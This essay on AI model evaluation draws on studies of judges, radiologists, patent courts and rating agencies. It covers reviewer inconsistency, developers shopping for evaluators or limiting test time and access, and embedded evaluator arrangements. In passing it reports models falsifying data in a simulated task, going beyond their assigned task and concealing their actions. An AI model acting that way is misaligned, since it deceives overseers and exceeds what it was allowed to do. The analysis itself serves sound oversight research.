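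These figures also show how much appeals matter. Applicants can appeal nearly every first decision that goes against them, often to a judge who hears new evidence. An AI evaluator's finding normally gets no such review unless the developer or a government arranges one. The 60% figure may therefore be more relevant to AI, though the cases in the two fields differ too much for the exact number to carry over.

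When the choice of reviewer changes the outcome, the consequences can be large enough that applicants would choose their own reviewer if they could. The US patent office assigns applications within a technical field to examiners without regard to the invention's merits, and some examiners grant patents more readily than others. Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist found in *What is a Patent Worth?* that startups that won a first patent because they were assigned a lenient examiner had on average 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later.

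The commercial courts of Delhi and Bengaluru have one of the cleaner systems of random assignment. Since 2020 a computer has assigned each new case to a judge at random, and the judge must normally offer mediation before a trial. Rao, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *Towards win-win*, measured each judge's tendency to settle disputes. For each case, they excluded all of the judge's cases involving the same firm, because a firm with many cases could otherwise have influenced its own measure. One bank had 471.

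In 1,490 cases where the plaintiff was a firm with published accounts, a judge one standard deviation more inclined to settle raised the chance of a settlement by 18 percentage points. In a smaller sample of 248 cases where such a firm was the defendant, the effect was 22 points. Being assigned such a judge increased a plaintiff firm's quarterly profits by about 18% and reduced a defendant firm's by about 30%, though the defendants later recovered part of the loss. The firms were mostly large and many were banks, so smaller businesses may fare differently.

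The Indian judges also differ from an examiner who reads a file and applies a threshold, because they explain the procedure and help the parties find terms. A judge's high settlement rate may therefore reflect skill at mediation as much as a preference for settling, and the leave-one-out measure can't separate the two.

### Why strictness is a poor guide to who misses most

A leniency measure ranks all reviewers on a single scale from strict to lenient. In their estimates, Maestas and colleagues assume that a lenient examiner would approve everyone a strict one would, plus some others. That is true if examiners see the same evidence and differ only in their thresholds. It can fail if some are better than others at telling cases apart, or if each examiner's judgement contains some noise of its own.

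Noise alone can make two reviewers disagree often even when they object at the same rate, so the gap between their rates is only a minimum for how often they would disagree. In the earlier example used to explain thresholds, test scores average 40 for safe models and 60 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 10. Two equally good reviewers both object above 50, but each runs their own tests, so the noise in their scores is independent. Each objects to 16% of safe models and 84% of dangerous ones, yet they disagree on 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or 27%, of all models.

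Differences in skill cause a worse problem, as a study of radiologists shows. When an emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray, whichever radiologist is on duty usually reads it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, examined 4.66 million of these X-rays from the US veterans' health service, read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. They counted how often each radiologist's patients were diagnosed with pneumonia. They also counted misses, meaning patients who had no diagnosis at first but got one between 12 hours and 10 days later. Most courts have no comparable count of misses, so studies of judges rarely measure anything beyond leniency.

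Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, so they can't all have been equally skilled. If radiologists A and B were equally skilled and B diagnosed four more patients in every hundred with pneumonia, each extra diagnosis would either catch a case that A would have missed or be a false alarm. B would therefore have to miss between zero and four fewer cases per hundred patients than A.

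The diagnosis rate rose from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th. The miss rate, ranked separately, rose from 0.2% to 1.8%. Some radiologists may have had harder patients, since assignment was slightly unbalanced in the full data. But radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more, and this link was even stronger in the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists.

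Less skilled radiologists may diagnose pneumonia in more patients because they know they could be wrong and consider a missed case very harmful, as Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains. The extra diagnoses catch some cases they would otherwise miss, but not enough to make up for their poorer reading of the images.

The example with test scores works the same way. For noise with any standard deviation *σ*, the earlier formula for the threshold with the lowest expected harm becomes

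50 + (*σ*²/20) ln[(1 − *p*)*a* / (*pc*)]

Here *p* is again the share of dangerous models, and *a* and *c* are the harms from a false alarm and a false clearance. The table applies the formula to three reviewers who share values and differ only in skill. Each considers a false clearance 11 times as bad as a false alarm, and each reviews 100 models, 20 of them dangerous.

| Standard deviation of noise | Best threshold | Objections | False alarms | False clearances |
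|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.7 | 23 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 44 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 38.6 | 61 | 43 | 1.5 |

The reviewer with 61 objections clears more dangerous models than either of the others and also objects to over half of the safe ones. Ranking the three reviewers by strictness would therefore wrongly identify this one as the safest.

Chan and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation between radiologists comes from skill and how much from values. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and most were close to this ratio (5.6 at the 10th percentile and 7.9 at the 90th). Equalising skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Equalising values would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses. The split between skill and values depends on assumptions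 about the shape of the noise, but the finding that radiologists differ in skill does not.

Making reviewers use the same threshold can increase harm. If the three reviewers in the table all had to use a threshold of 45, the best one would raise 13 false alarms instead of 3, and the worst one would clear 3.2 dangerous models instead of 1.5. Their combined expected harm would rise by about 11%. Similarly, when Chan and colleagues simulated a single threshold for all radiologists, patients were worse off overall. Letting the threshold vary with skill helped a little, and improving the skill of the weakest radiologists helped far more.

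The same finding casts some doubt on the estimates for disability examiners. Assuming that radiologists differ only in strictness would imply, implausibly, that treating patients for pneumonia makes them more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. Yet the radiology data passed the usual checks for that assumption. Maestas and colleagues found in a similar check that examiners who were lenient on some illnesses were also lenient on nearly all others, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. If examiners also rank applicants differently, the share of applicants whose result depends on the examiner is probably higher than 23%.

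### Comparing AI evaluators

Measuring how lenient each AI evaluator is will not work any time soon. If two evaluators each object to about half of the models they see, each would need to review about 200 models before a 10-percentage-point gap between their objection rates was twice its standard error. With ten models each, the gap would have to exceed 44 points. Developers also choose who tests which models, so even a large gap might come from differences between the models.

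Comparing judges requires randomly assigned cases because one judge normally hears each case. AI evaluators are easier to compare because a developer can give the same model to several of them. Any disagreement must then come from the evaluators or the conditions they worked under, so testing even a few models this way would show something about how much results depend on the evaluator.

Several evaluators often test the same model, but seldom for the same thing. Apollo measured how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data in a simulated task, while the British institute looked at whether it went beyond its assigned task. One could find little to worry about and the other a lot, and both could be right. Joint exercises between governments don't necessarily provide comparable verdicts either, since a member that only writes or translates tasks, as Kenya's institute seems to have done, doesn't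 reach a verdict of its own.

Two groups of testers did ask nearly the same question about Astra, and OpenAI's own experts got it to break into hardened targets while Irregular did not. This is probably because OpenAI's experts drew better performance from the model, and has little to do with thresholds. In this respect AI evaluators are more like the Indian judges than the radiologists, because part of their job is to produce the performance they measure.

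Less skilled AI evaluators may therefore object to fewer models, whereas less skilled radiologists may diagnose more patients to be safe. An evaluator with poor prompts and tools sees weak performance and may not realize that better testing would have revealed more. Suppose dangerous models would score 60 on average with skilled testing, but this evaluator gets an average of 50 and objects only to scores above 50. The evaluator then clears half of the dangerous models instead of 16%, and objects to fewer models overall. A low rate of objections could thus mean that an evaluator is lenient, bad at getting models to perform, or very good at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

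Two evaluators could separate these explanations if they had equal time and access, recorded their verdicts independently and then exchanged their raw results. If they then agreed, the original disagreement came from the testing. If they still disagreed, it came from how they read the evidence or how much of it they required. People who judge AI models do disagree in this second way. Anthropic and OpenAI use different thresholds for the same virology test, and chemistry experts disagreed widely about Claude Mythos 5.1.

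AI evaluators' values may also differ more than those of radiologists. The radiologists had similar training, treated the same disease and mostly agreed on how bad a miss was. AI evaluators include people who think a false clearance could contribute to a catastrophe and people who doubt that current tests show much danger. Chan and colleagues found that a common threshold helps more than better skill only when reviewers' values are far from those of the people they serve. This could be true of some AI evaluators, and if so, an agreed threshold would help more than it would among radiologists.

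### What happens to these differences when there is one reviewer

Giving all of a domain's cases to one reviewer removes the luck of which reviewer a case gets, but the overall results then depend on who that reviewer is. TRAC's 2024 list includes a court in Atlanta where only one judge had decided at least 100 asylum cases. That judge denied 79.4% of them, and the list marks the court's range of denial rates as not applicable. If San Francisco had only one judge, the court's denial rate could be anything from 1.3% to 91.6%, depending on who got the job.

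A single evaluator has advantages for AI developers. Companies with similar models could expect similar treatment, and each could learn from earlier reviews what the evaluator requires. Whether the public is better off depends on which evaluator it is. The disability figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. With thousands of examiners, the strict and the lenient ones partly offset each other in the total number of people who get benefits. Applying one examiner's standard to all 2.2 million applicants would have made decisions more consistent, but the total would have depended on the examiner. If every examiner had been as strict as the one at the 1st percentile, about 97,000 fewer applicants would have received benefits. If every examiner had been as lenient as the one at the 99th percentile, about 143,000 more would have.

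A domain with two evaluators is only slightly better protected than a domain with one, and its decisions can look more consistent than they are. In Honolulu, which had two judges, one denied 36.8% of asylum claims and the other 58.0%. The two judges in Batavia, New York, denied 80.0% and 82.1%, and someone who saw only those rates might conclude that the choice of judge hardly matters. Agreement between two evaluators on biological risk could likewise mean that the evidence is clear, or that the two happen to have similar thresholds.

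When only one evaluator covers a domain, its view of how bad a false alarm is compared with a false clearance applies to every developer it reviews, even if no one else shares that view. It is also harder to notice when that view is unusual. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could identify the Miami judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombians as an outlier because other judges in the same building were deciding similar claims. If only one evaluator assesses a model's capacity for deception, there are no other evaluators' decisions to compare with its own.

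## What happens when the reviewed party can choose the reviewer

If litigants can choose their judge, rather than being assigned one at random, they can look for one whose habits suit them. Lawyers call it judge shopping when someone files a case where a preferred judge is likely to hear it. The AI equivalent is evaluator shopping, in which a developer chooses, times or repeats reviews to get a favourable evaluator or result.

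Shopping for a reviewer is hard to prove from results alone, because a court that attracts unusual cases will have unusual results even if its judge is typical. The best evidence comes from a federal court in Texas, where patent owners could choose their judge with certainty for nearly four years and then suddenly lost that ability.

### Patent cases in Waco, Texas

American federal district courts nearly always assign cases by some form of random draw. But many districts are split into divisions, and the draw usually includes only the judges of the division where the plaintiff files. If that division has one judge, the plaintiff knows who will hear the case. Alan Albright, a patent litigator for nearly two decades, became a judge in the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He lived in Austin but set up his chambers 100 miles away in Waco, where he was the only district judge. A patent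 owner could sue there if the accused company had a place of business anywhere in the district, which includes Austin and its many technology firms, so the case needed no connection to Waco.

*Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* (Anderson and Gugliuzza, 2021) describes how Albright advertised his Waco courtroom through talks to patent lawyers, comments to the media, and his own procedures and rulings. Waco received five patent cases in 2016 and 2017 combined, and nearly 800 in 2020, more than a fifth of all patent cases in the country. Federal judges earn a fixed salary however many cases they attract, so a reviewer may seek business even when it brings no extra pay.

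Speed was a large part of Albright's appeal to patent owners. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) explains why. A company accused of infringement can ask the patent office to reconsider whether the patent is valid, but the review takes about 18 months, and the office often refuses if a trial will come first. Albright's standard timetable put the trial at about 18 months. Lawyers also believed that he rarely paused a case for such a review, rarely struck down patents for covering things that cannot legally be patented, and rarely moved a case to another court. If they were right, even a company with a strong defence faced high costs in Waco and had good reason to settle.

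Senators complained about the concentration of cases, and the Chief Justice asked a committee of judges to look into it. On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random among the district's twelve judges. Albright's share of new cases fell from 100% to an average of about 11%. That figure excludes cases in which a plaintiff sued again over a patent already before one of the judges, because those still went to that judge.

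Ganglmair and colleagues compared monthly filings in the Western District with filings in other federal district courts, before and after the order, to separate its effect from national trends. New filings immediately fell by about 54 a month, from 76 to 22, a drop of 71%. A comparison group built from the ten next most popular patent courts had no comparable drop. One plaintiff had filed unusually many cases in June 2022, but leaving out all of its cases only reduced the estimated drop to 48 a month.

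Their model of a plaintiff's decision explains why removing the choice of judge can make cases disappear instead of merely moving them. Let *ω* be the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *W* the award, *c* the plaintiff's legal costs, *N* the future licence income that the plaintiff loses if the court invalidates the patent, and *μ* the chance of invalidation if the plaintiff loses. Going to trial is then worth

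*ωW* − (1 − *ω*)*μN* − *c*

Suppose the plaintiff has an even chance of winning $1 million, would lose $3 million in licence income if the patent fell, and has costs of $250,000. If *μ* is 1/8 before Albright and 1/4 before any other judge, the case is worth $62,500 before Albright and minus $125,000 before another judge. With a one-in-ten chance of drawing Albright, it is worth about minus $106,000, and the plaintiff does not sue. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest we should expect the owners of valuable patents that a court might well invalidate to leave.

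Most plaintiffs who had used Waco stopped filing there, and the rest filed less. Companies that make their money by enforcing patents and sell no products cut their filings by about as much as other plaintiffs. The patents in later cases came from smaller international families, averaging 5.3 related patents, down from 7.5, and had gone through fewer repeat rounds of examination. Both changes fit the prediction that owners of valuable but weak patents would leave, though several other measures of value and quality showed no clear change.

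In *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation*, Helmers and Love (2025) estimate that during the earlier rise in filings, the chance to pick Albright produced around 460 patent cases over 33 months that nobody would otherwise have filed, in addition to cases that plaintiffs would have filed in other courts. The later fall in Waco's filings is much better established than what happened to the cases it lost. Ganglmair and colleagues see no clear increase in other courts and suggest that most of the missing cases were never filed. But in a footnote they consider it reasonable to apply the earlier study's split, in which a third of Albright's cases were new and two thirds came from other courts. Two thirds of 54 is 36 cases a month, which might be hard to notice if plaintiffs spread them over dozens of courts.

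Random assignment also made it possible to compare Albright with his colleagues on similar cases. He received 34 of the new cases and the others received 164. He scheduled the main hearing on what the patent covers about 100 days earlier than they did, and the trial about 212 days earlier. The size of the trial gap is uncertain because only 27 cases had a trial date and the simple averages differ by 138 days rather than 212, but its direction matches his published timetable.

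The evidence that defendants behaved differently before Albright is much weaker. In his 34 cases, no defendant asked for a pause during a patent office review or asked him to strike down a patent for covering something unpatentable. In the other 164 cases, defendants made the first request in three and the second in four. Ganglmair and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, the first only at the 10% level. But if defendants in Albright's cases had made these requests at the same rates as elsewhere, there would still be a 53% chance of no request for a pause in 34 cases, and a 43% chance of no request to strike down a patent on those grounds. His cases settled about as often as his colleagues' (85% and 87%). Settlement terms are usually confidential, so nobody knows whether plaintiffs got more money in his court.

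Helmers and Love received funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, which are often sued over patents. The funding is a reason for some caution about their interpretations, such as the suggestion that Waco attracted suits over weak patents. It matters little for the finding that filings fell, which anyone can check in court records. The journal version, by Helmers, Ganglmair and Love (2026), in *Randomly Albright*, has the same main findings.

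Plaintiffs therefore highly valued being able to choose Albright, although it is unclear how much better their cases turned out. They chose him for his reputation, and a developer could choose an evaluator the same way, even if nobody has measured the evaluator's actual threshold.

### Challenges to federal policy and large bankruptcies

Until 2025, a single judge's order in a suit against the federal government could block a policy for the whole country, which made the choice of judge especially valuable. The Supreme Court restricted such orders that year but did not rule out every kind of judgment with a similar effect. Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in Amarillo, Texas, in 2019. According to Ganglmair and colleagues, activist litigants have since obtained orders from him that preserved immigration policies of the first Trump administration and suspended the approval of the abortion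 pill mifepristone. Terry Doughty, who hears most civil cases in Monroe, Louisiana, blocked a vaccine mandate for healthcare workers.

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, urged them to assign suits of this kind across a whole district. The guidance is not binding, and Kacsmaryk's court decided not to change its practice. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, including one that would cap the chance of drawing any particular judge.

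Large bankruptcies are closer to the situation in AI because the party under supervision chooses who supervises it. A company that wants to reorganise its debts under Chapter 11 can often file in any of several places, including where it is incorporated, where it has its main office, and where an affiliate has already filed. Large companies have used these rules to file in small court divisions where a judge they prefer hears all or nearly all cases. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, is the best-known example. The judge then oversees the company's dealings with its creditors and people it may have injured, none of whom had a say in where it filed.

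A company's choice of bankruptcy judge may still do less damage than a litigant's choice of judge in a challenge to national policy. A bankruptcy case affects the claims on one company, and Congress could restrict the most contested bankruptcy practices without changing who hears the cases. An AI evaluation is closer to a policy challenge in whom it can affect, since a false clearance could harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

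### The defence of single-judge divisions

Mitch McConnell wrote the fullest defence of these courts, *Single-Minded Criticism of Single Judge Divisions*, in 2024, when he led the Republicans in the US Senate. He first argues that they give people local access to justice. Congress lets people sue the federal government where they live, and the government has lawyers in every district, whereas an ordinary citizen may struggle to travel. He adds that random assignment across a large rural district would force judges to spend whole days on the road.

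These are good reasons to keep a courthouse in Amarillo, but they do not explain why patent owners with no local ties filed in Waco in large numbers and mostly stopped once they could no longer be sure of getting Albright. Inconvenience may explain part of the drop, since random assignment could send a case to a distant judge in a district of more than 50 counties. But plaintiffs did not move their cases to Austin either, although many technology companies are there.

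McConnell points out that litigants of all political views have used single-judge divisions. From 1968 Judge William Wayne Justice sat in Tyler, Texas, and heard every case filed in four of his district's six divisions. The federal government took its desegregation suits against Texas to him because it knew he would hear them. McConnell concludes that today's critics object to the rulings more than to the way courts assign cases. He may well be right about some of them, but the example of Judge Justice supports the critics' factual claim that litigants who can predict the judge will file accordingly. McConnell accepts that judges acting in good faith can reach different judgments.

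His remedy for bad rulings is appeal, which he says can take only days when necessary. Appeal works best for orders against the federal government, which has the money and the motive to pursue it. It does little for parties who settle, as they did in almost nine out of ten finished patent cases in the Waco sample. AI developers and their critics usually have nowhere to appeal.

Expertise and speed are better reasons to choose Albright than to choose a generalist in a rural courthouse. He knew patent law from long practice, and Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change as a move from a fast, expert and possibly biased judge to slower, less specialised and possibly less biased ones. But a court can provide expertise without letting plaintiffs choose the judge, for example by assigning cases at random among several judges with patent experience. Speed also helped plaintiffs, because an early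 trial could prevent the patent office from reviewing the patent.

Expertise is a stronger argument in AI evaluation. If only one organisation can test well for deception, sending some models to less capable testers would let more dangerous models through. That justifies using the specialist, but it doesn't justify letting the developer decide whether the specialist sees a model, or for how long.

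### Why adding reviewers does not stop shopping

Recruiting more evaluators, the obvious response to concentration, can make matters worse if developers still choose among them. Suppose four evaluators clear 5%, 10%, 15% and 40% of the dangerous models they see. If evaluators were assigned at random, a dangerous model would have a 17.5% chance of being cleared. A developer who knows these rates would pick the fourth evaluator, raising that chance to 40%.

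A developer who may go from one evaluator to the next until one clears the model does better still. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears a dangerous model is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.56

The table adds a fifth evaluator as good as the best of the first four.

| How the model gets its evaluator | Dangerous models cleared, four evaluators | Dangerous models cleared, five evaluators |
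|---|---|---|
| By lot | 17.5% | 15% |
| Developer picks the most lenient | 40% | 40% |
| Developer may try all of them | 56% | 59% |

The new evaluator improves the average, makes no difference to a developer who already has a favourite, and gives a developer who tries every evaluator one more chance of being cleared by mistake. Trying every evaluator helps the developer even if none of them is lenient. If each of the four cleared just 10% of dangerous models, a developer who tried them all would still get 34% cleared. The figures would be lower if the evaluators tended to miss the same models. If every dangerous model that a stricter evaluator misses also gets past the most lenient one, trying all four gains the developer nothing over picking the one that clears 40%.

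Shopping also makes a clearance less informative. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that each of the four evaluators clears 90% of safe ones. If an evaluator chosen at random clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5%. If the developer can try all four and publishes only a favourable result, the chance falls only to about 12%. A reader who doesn't know about the other attempts will assume it is 5%, so the developer gains most from shopping when it can keep failed attempts secret.

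Evidence from credit ratings supports the worry about competition. Companies that issue bonds pay rating agencies to judge how likely they are to repay, and for decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which gained market share faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the yields investors demanded less closely and predicted default less accurately.

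Shopping in the narrow sense is only one possible explanation, since most large American bond issuers already had ratings from both older agencies. Competition from a third agency made those two less reliable, perhaps by making them more eager to please the companies that paid them or less willing to spend money protecting their reputations.

Vehicle emissions tests are a more direct comparison. In many places, car owners choose which private garage tests their car. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Owners of polluting cars want a pass more than an accurate result, and other people breathe the fumes. Where rules cap prices, leniency is also one of the few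 ways garages can compete.

AI evaluation has some of the same features. A developer gains from a clearance whether or not it is correct, and much of the harm from a false one would fall on outsiders. But there are only a handful of AI evaluators, instead of thousands, and developers, governments and journalists read their reports closely. A garage risks very little by passing one dirty car, while an evaluator that clears a model later used in a serious attack could lose its reputation if someone traces the attack to the model.

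### What AI developers control

AI developers have more control over their reviewers than the Waco plaintiffs had over Judge Albright. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that frontier companies largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. In their view, independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote such evaluation, and would benefit from stronger requirements, but statements from evaluators and the companies support much of their description.

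A developer first chooses which evaluators may test its model. Anthropic, for example, recently reportedly refused to let the British AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer can usually release a model that a particular evaluator has never seen. Patent plaintiffs in Waco had no similar option, because they could choose among courts but still needed a judge to enforce a patent.

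Developers also decide how long a test lasts and what the testers can use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now get days with a model rather than the weeks they used to get. Researchers often have to share one connection to the model with other testers, and soon reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

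Chan's remark is evidence of pressure but not of its effect, since he did not say that METR had ever softened a finding. But even a strict evaluator can wrongly clear a model when testing is limited, because too little time or computing power hides what the model can do, just as poor prompts and tools do. A developer that cannot choose a lenient evaluator can therefore get much the same result, intentionally or not, by giving a strict one less time.

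Finally, developers influence what becomes public. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said these evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that set out conditions for the companies to meet first.

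Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters report, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

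The fear of leaks is reasonable. An embedded evaluator may see training methods and plans that would be very valuable to a competitor, and evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool of people. But the same facts can be relevant to a model's risk, as another person with experience of the companies told Reuters. For example, how a developer trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why the model conceals its actions. If the developer makes the final decision on what to delete, readers can't tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a risk. They can judge a little better if the evaluator may say publicly whether the deletions were reasonable, as METR once did after reading an unredacted safety document.

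Reuters reports that the parties discussed a protection that would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, METR could not be embedded at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the second company would need another evaluator. The number of evaluators might grow, but each would know only one developer's models and depend on that developer for access, and nobody could compare the companies from the inside.

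### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models, try to break their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Faculty's staff can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to Anthropic's employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

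Most evaluators are too small to take on much more work, which is one cause of concentration that the arrangement could reduce. The sum is also very large for the field. Spread evenly over the five years, Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, compared with the British institute's budget of £66 million.

Anthropic chose its evaluator and is paying it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and is paying directly because neither source exists yet. Anthropic also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the evaluator therefore have to settle these questions between themselves, and the answers determine how independent the review is.

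Accenture has other business with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, it was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A report that a Claude model was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales of Claude-based services. Auditors of company accounts face a similar conflict when they also sell consulting to the company they audit.

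Still, Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, and it would survive losing Anthropic's business. A small nonprofit whose whole programme depends on access to a few companies' models might find it harder to risk a quarrel. Anthropic also says that the work will draw on Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which specialist evaluators may lack. It is hard to say which conflict of interest is worse without knowing how much Accenture earns from Claude, how Anthropic can end the contract, and whether Accenture can publish over Anthropic's objection.

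Four weeks later Anthropic added METR as a second embedded evaluator, with fewer commercial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic, which is in early talks with several other organisations. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds equity in the company under review and also address financial and operational dependence. METR's work will be a useful check on Accenture's if both examine some of the same questions and both can publish what they find. If they divide the questions between them, each question will still be assessed by only one evaluator.

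### Opportunity and evidence of shopping

All of this shows that AI developers can shop for evaluators, but not that they do. In Waco, researchers could see plaintiffs leave after losing the power to choose their judge. No AI developer has lost the power to choose its evaluator, so nobody can make the same comparison.

The public record contains a refusal of access, short and restricted tests, negotiations over publication, and direct payment of an evaluator by the company it reviews. It does not contain a clear case of a developer dropping an evaluator over a harsh report, or commissioning several reviews of the same question and publishing only the most favourable. The refusal of access to the British institute comes closest to shopping for a lenient reviewer, but the motive can't be inferred from the refusal alone, and Anthropic had earlier changed its defences in response to that institute's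 findings. Developers also have ordinary reasons for the other restrictions. A test may be short because the company is racing to release a product, and access may be limited because computing power is scarce.

Developers do allow some unflattering findings to appear. Irregular published its conclusion that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability could pose a real-world risk, and the British institute reported that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task. Irregular's finding is weak evidence against reviewer shopping because, as Leicht argues, a finding of alarming ability can also advertise a model. The institute's finding is stronger evidence, since customers don't want a model that ignores its limits. Reports that a developer's safeguards failed, or that the developer broke its own safety commitments, would be stronger still.

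The small number of evaluators makes it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient one. A developer that wants a test for deception has few organisations to choose from, and people notice if it turns away a well-known one. If each domain had thirty evaluators, a developer could avoid the strictest ten without attracting attention. For now, developers have more room to manipulate the length and terms of a review than the choice of reviewer.

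Outsiders could look for signs that a developer had shopped for a favorable evaluator if developers published a list of every outside review they had sought for a model. The list would give each review's dates, terms and payment, and would include reviews that an evaluator declined, abandoned or never published. Current reports contain little of this information, and Staufer and colleagues found that the reports rarely disclose even how developers chose and paid the evaluators.

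## What happens when one reviewer handles every case

Suppose a law sent every frontier model to the same evaluator and stopped developers from choosing, timing or repeating their reviews. Developers could no longer shop for a favourable review, but one organisation's mistakes would affect every model. That could be better or worse than several organisations separately making the same number of mistakes, depending on how much harm a single mistake can do.

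### Ten dangerous models

Suppose ten developers each build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Every test method has a 10% chance of missing this danger, for instance because its questions cover the wrong laboratory skills. If all ten developers use the same method, there is a 10% chance that it misses the danger in all ten models and a 90% chance that it misses none. If they use ten methods whose flaws are independent, the chance of missing the danger in all ten models is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, but the chance of missing it in at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

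On average, one model gets through in either case. The table shows how likely a disaster is, depending on how many missed models it takes to cause one.

| Missed models needed for a disaster | One shared method | Ten independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | one in ten billion |

If a single missed model is enough to cause harm, the shared method is far safer than ten independent methods with the same 10% miss rate. Each independent method would need a miss rate of about 1% for the ten together to be as safe. Biological weapons may well be such a case, because an attacker needs only one capable model and can try them all.

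Independent methods are safer if a disaster requires at least three missed models. Security teams might contain attacks that rely on one model, especially if its developer can withdraw it, but not attacks that use ten at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of missed models, the expected harm is 10 units with the shared method and 1.9 with independent ones. If each missed model adds the same amount of harm, both arrangements have the same expected harm.

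This calculation assumes that a miss is never corrected, which understates the advantage of independent methods. If nine developers find that their models can help make a weapon, the tenth has good reason to doubt its own reassuring result and test again. Developers who share one method don't get that warning. But once somebody finds a flaw in a shared method, a single repair protects all ten models.

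In practice, evaluation methods share some of their components. If half of each method's 10% risk comes from a flaw common to all ten, the chance of missing every model is about 5% and the chance of missing at least one is 45%. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology test, so a mistake in its answer key would distort both companies' results.

### Why everyone may choose the same method

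Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when that algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the applicant ranked second. If that firm had made its own ranking, it would get its own top choice unless the other firm had already hired them. An independent top choice can be a better hire than a shared second choice, even if the independent ranking is somewhat less accurate. Yet each firm may do better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, so both can adopt it and end up with worse hires on average than if neither had.

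The result doesn't apply directly to AI evaluation, because clearing one developer's model doesn't use up anything another developer needs. But the conflict between individual and collective interests is similar. A developer that hires the most respected evaluator is acting sensibly, and so is a government that adopts the most respected test. Neither has much reason to consider that its choice makes everyone's mistakes more alike.

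Monoculture may not do much harm overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much total welfare can fall in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. This is somewhat reassuring about hiring but less so about dangerous models, because a total can hide how the losses are distributed. In the earlier example, the average number of missed models is the same with one method as with ten.

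*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of good applicants would be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 5%, it is 50 times the rate expected from independent mistakes.

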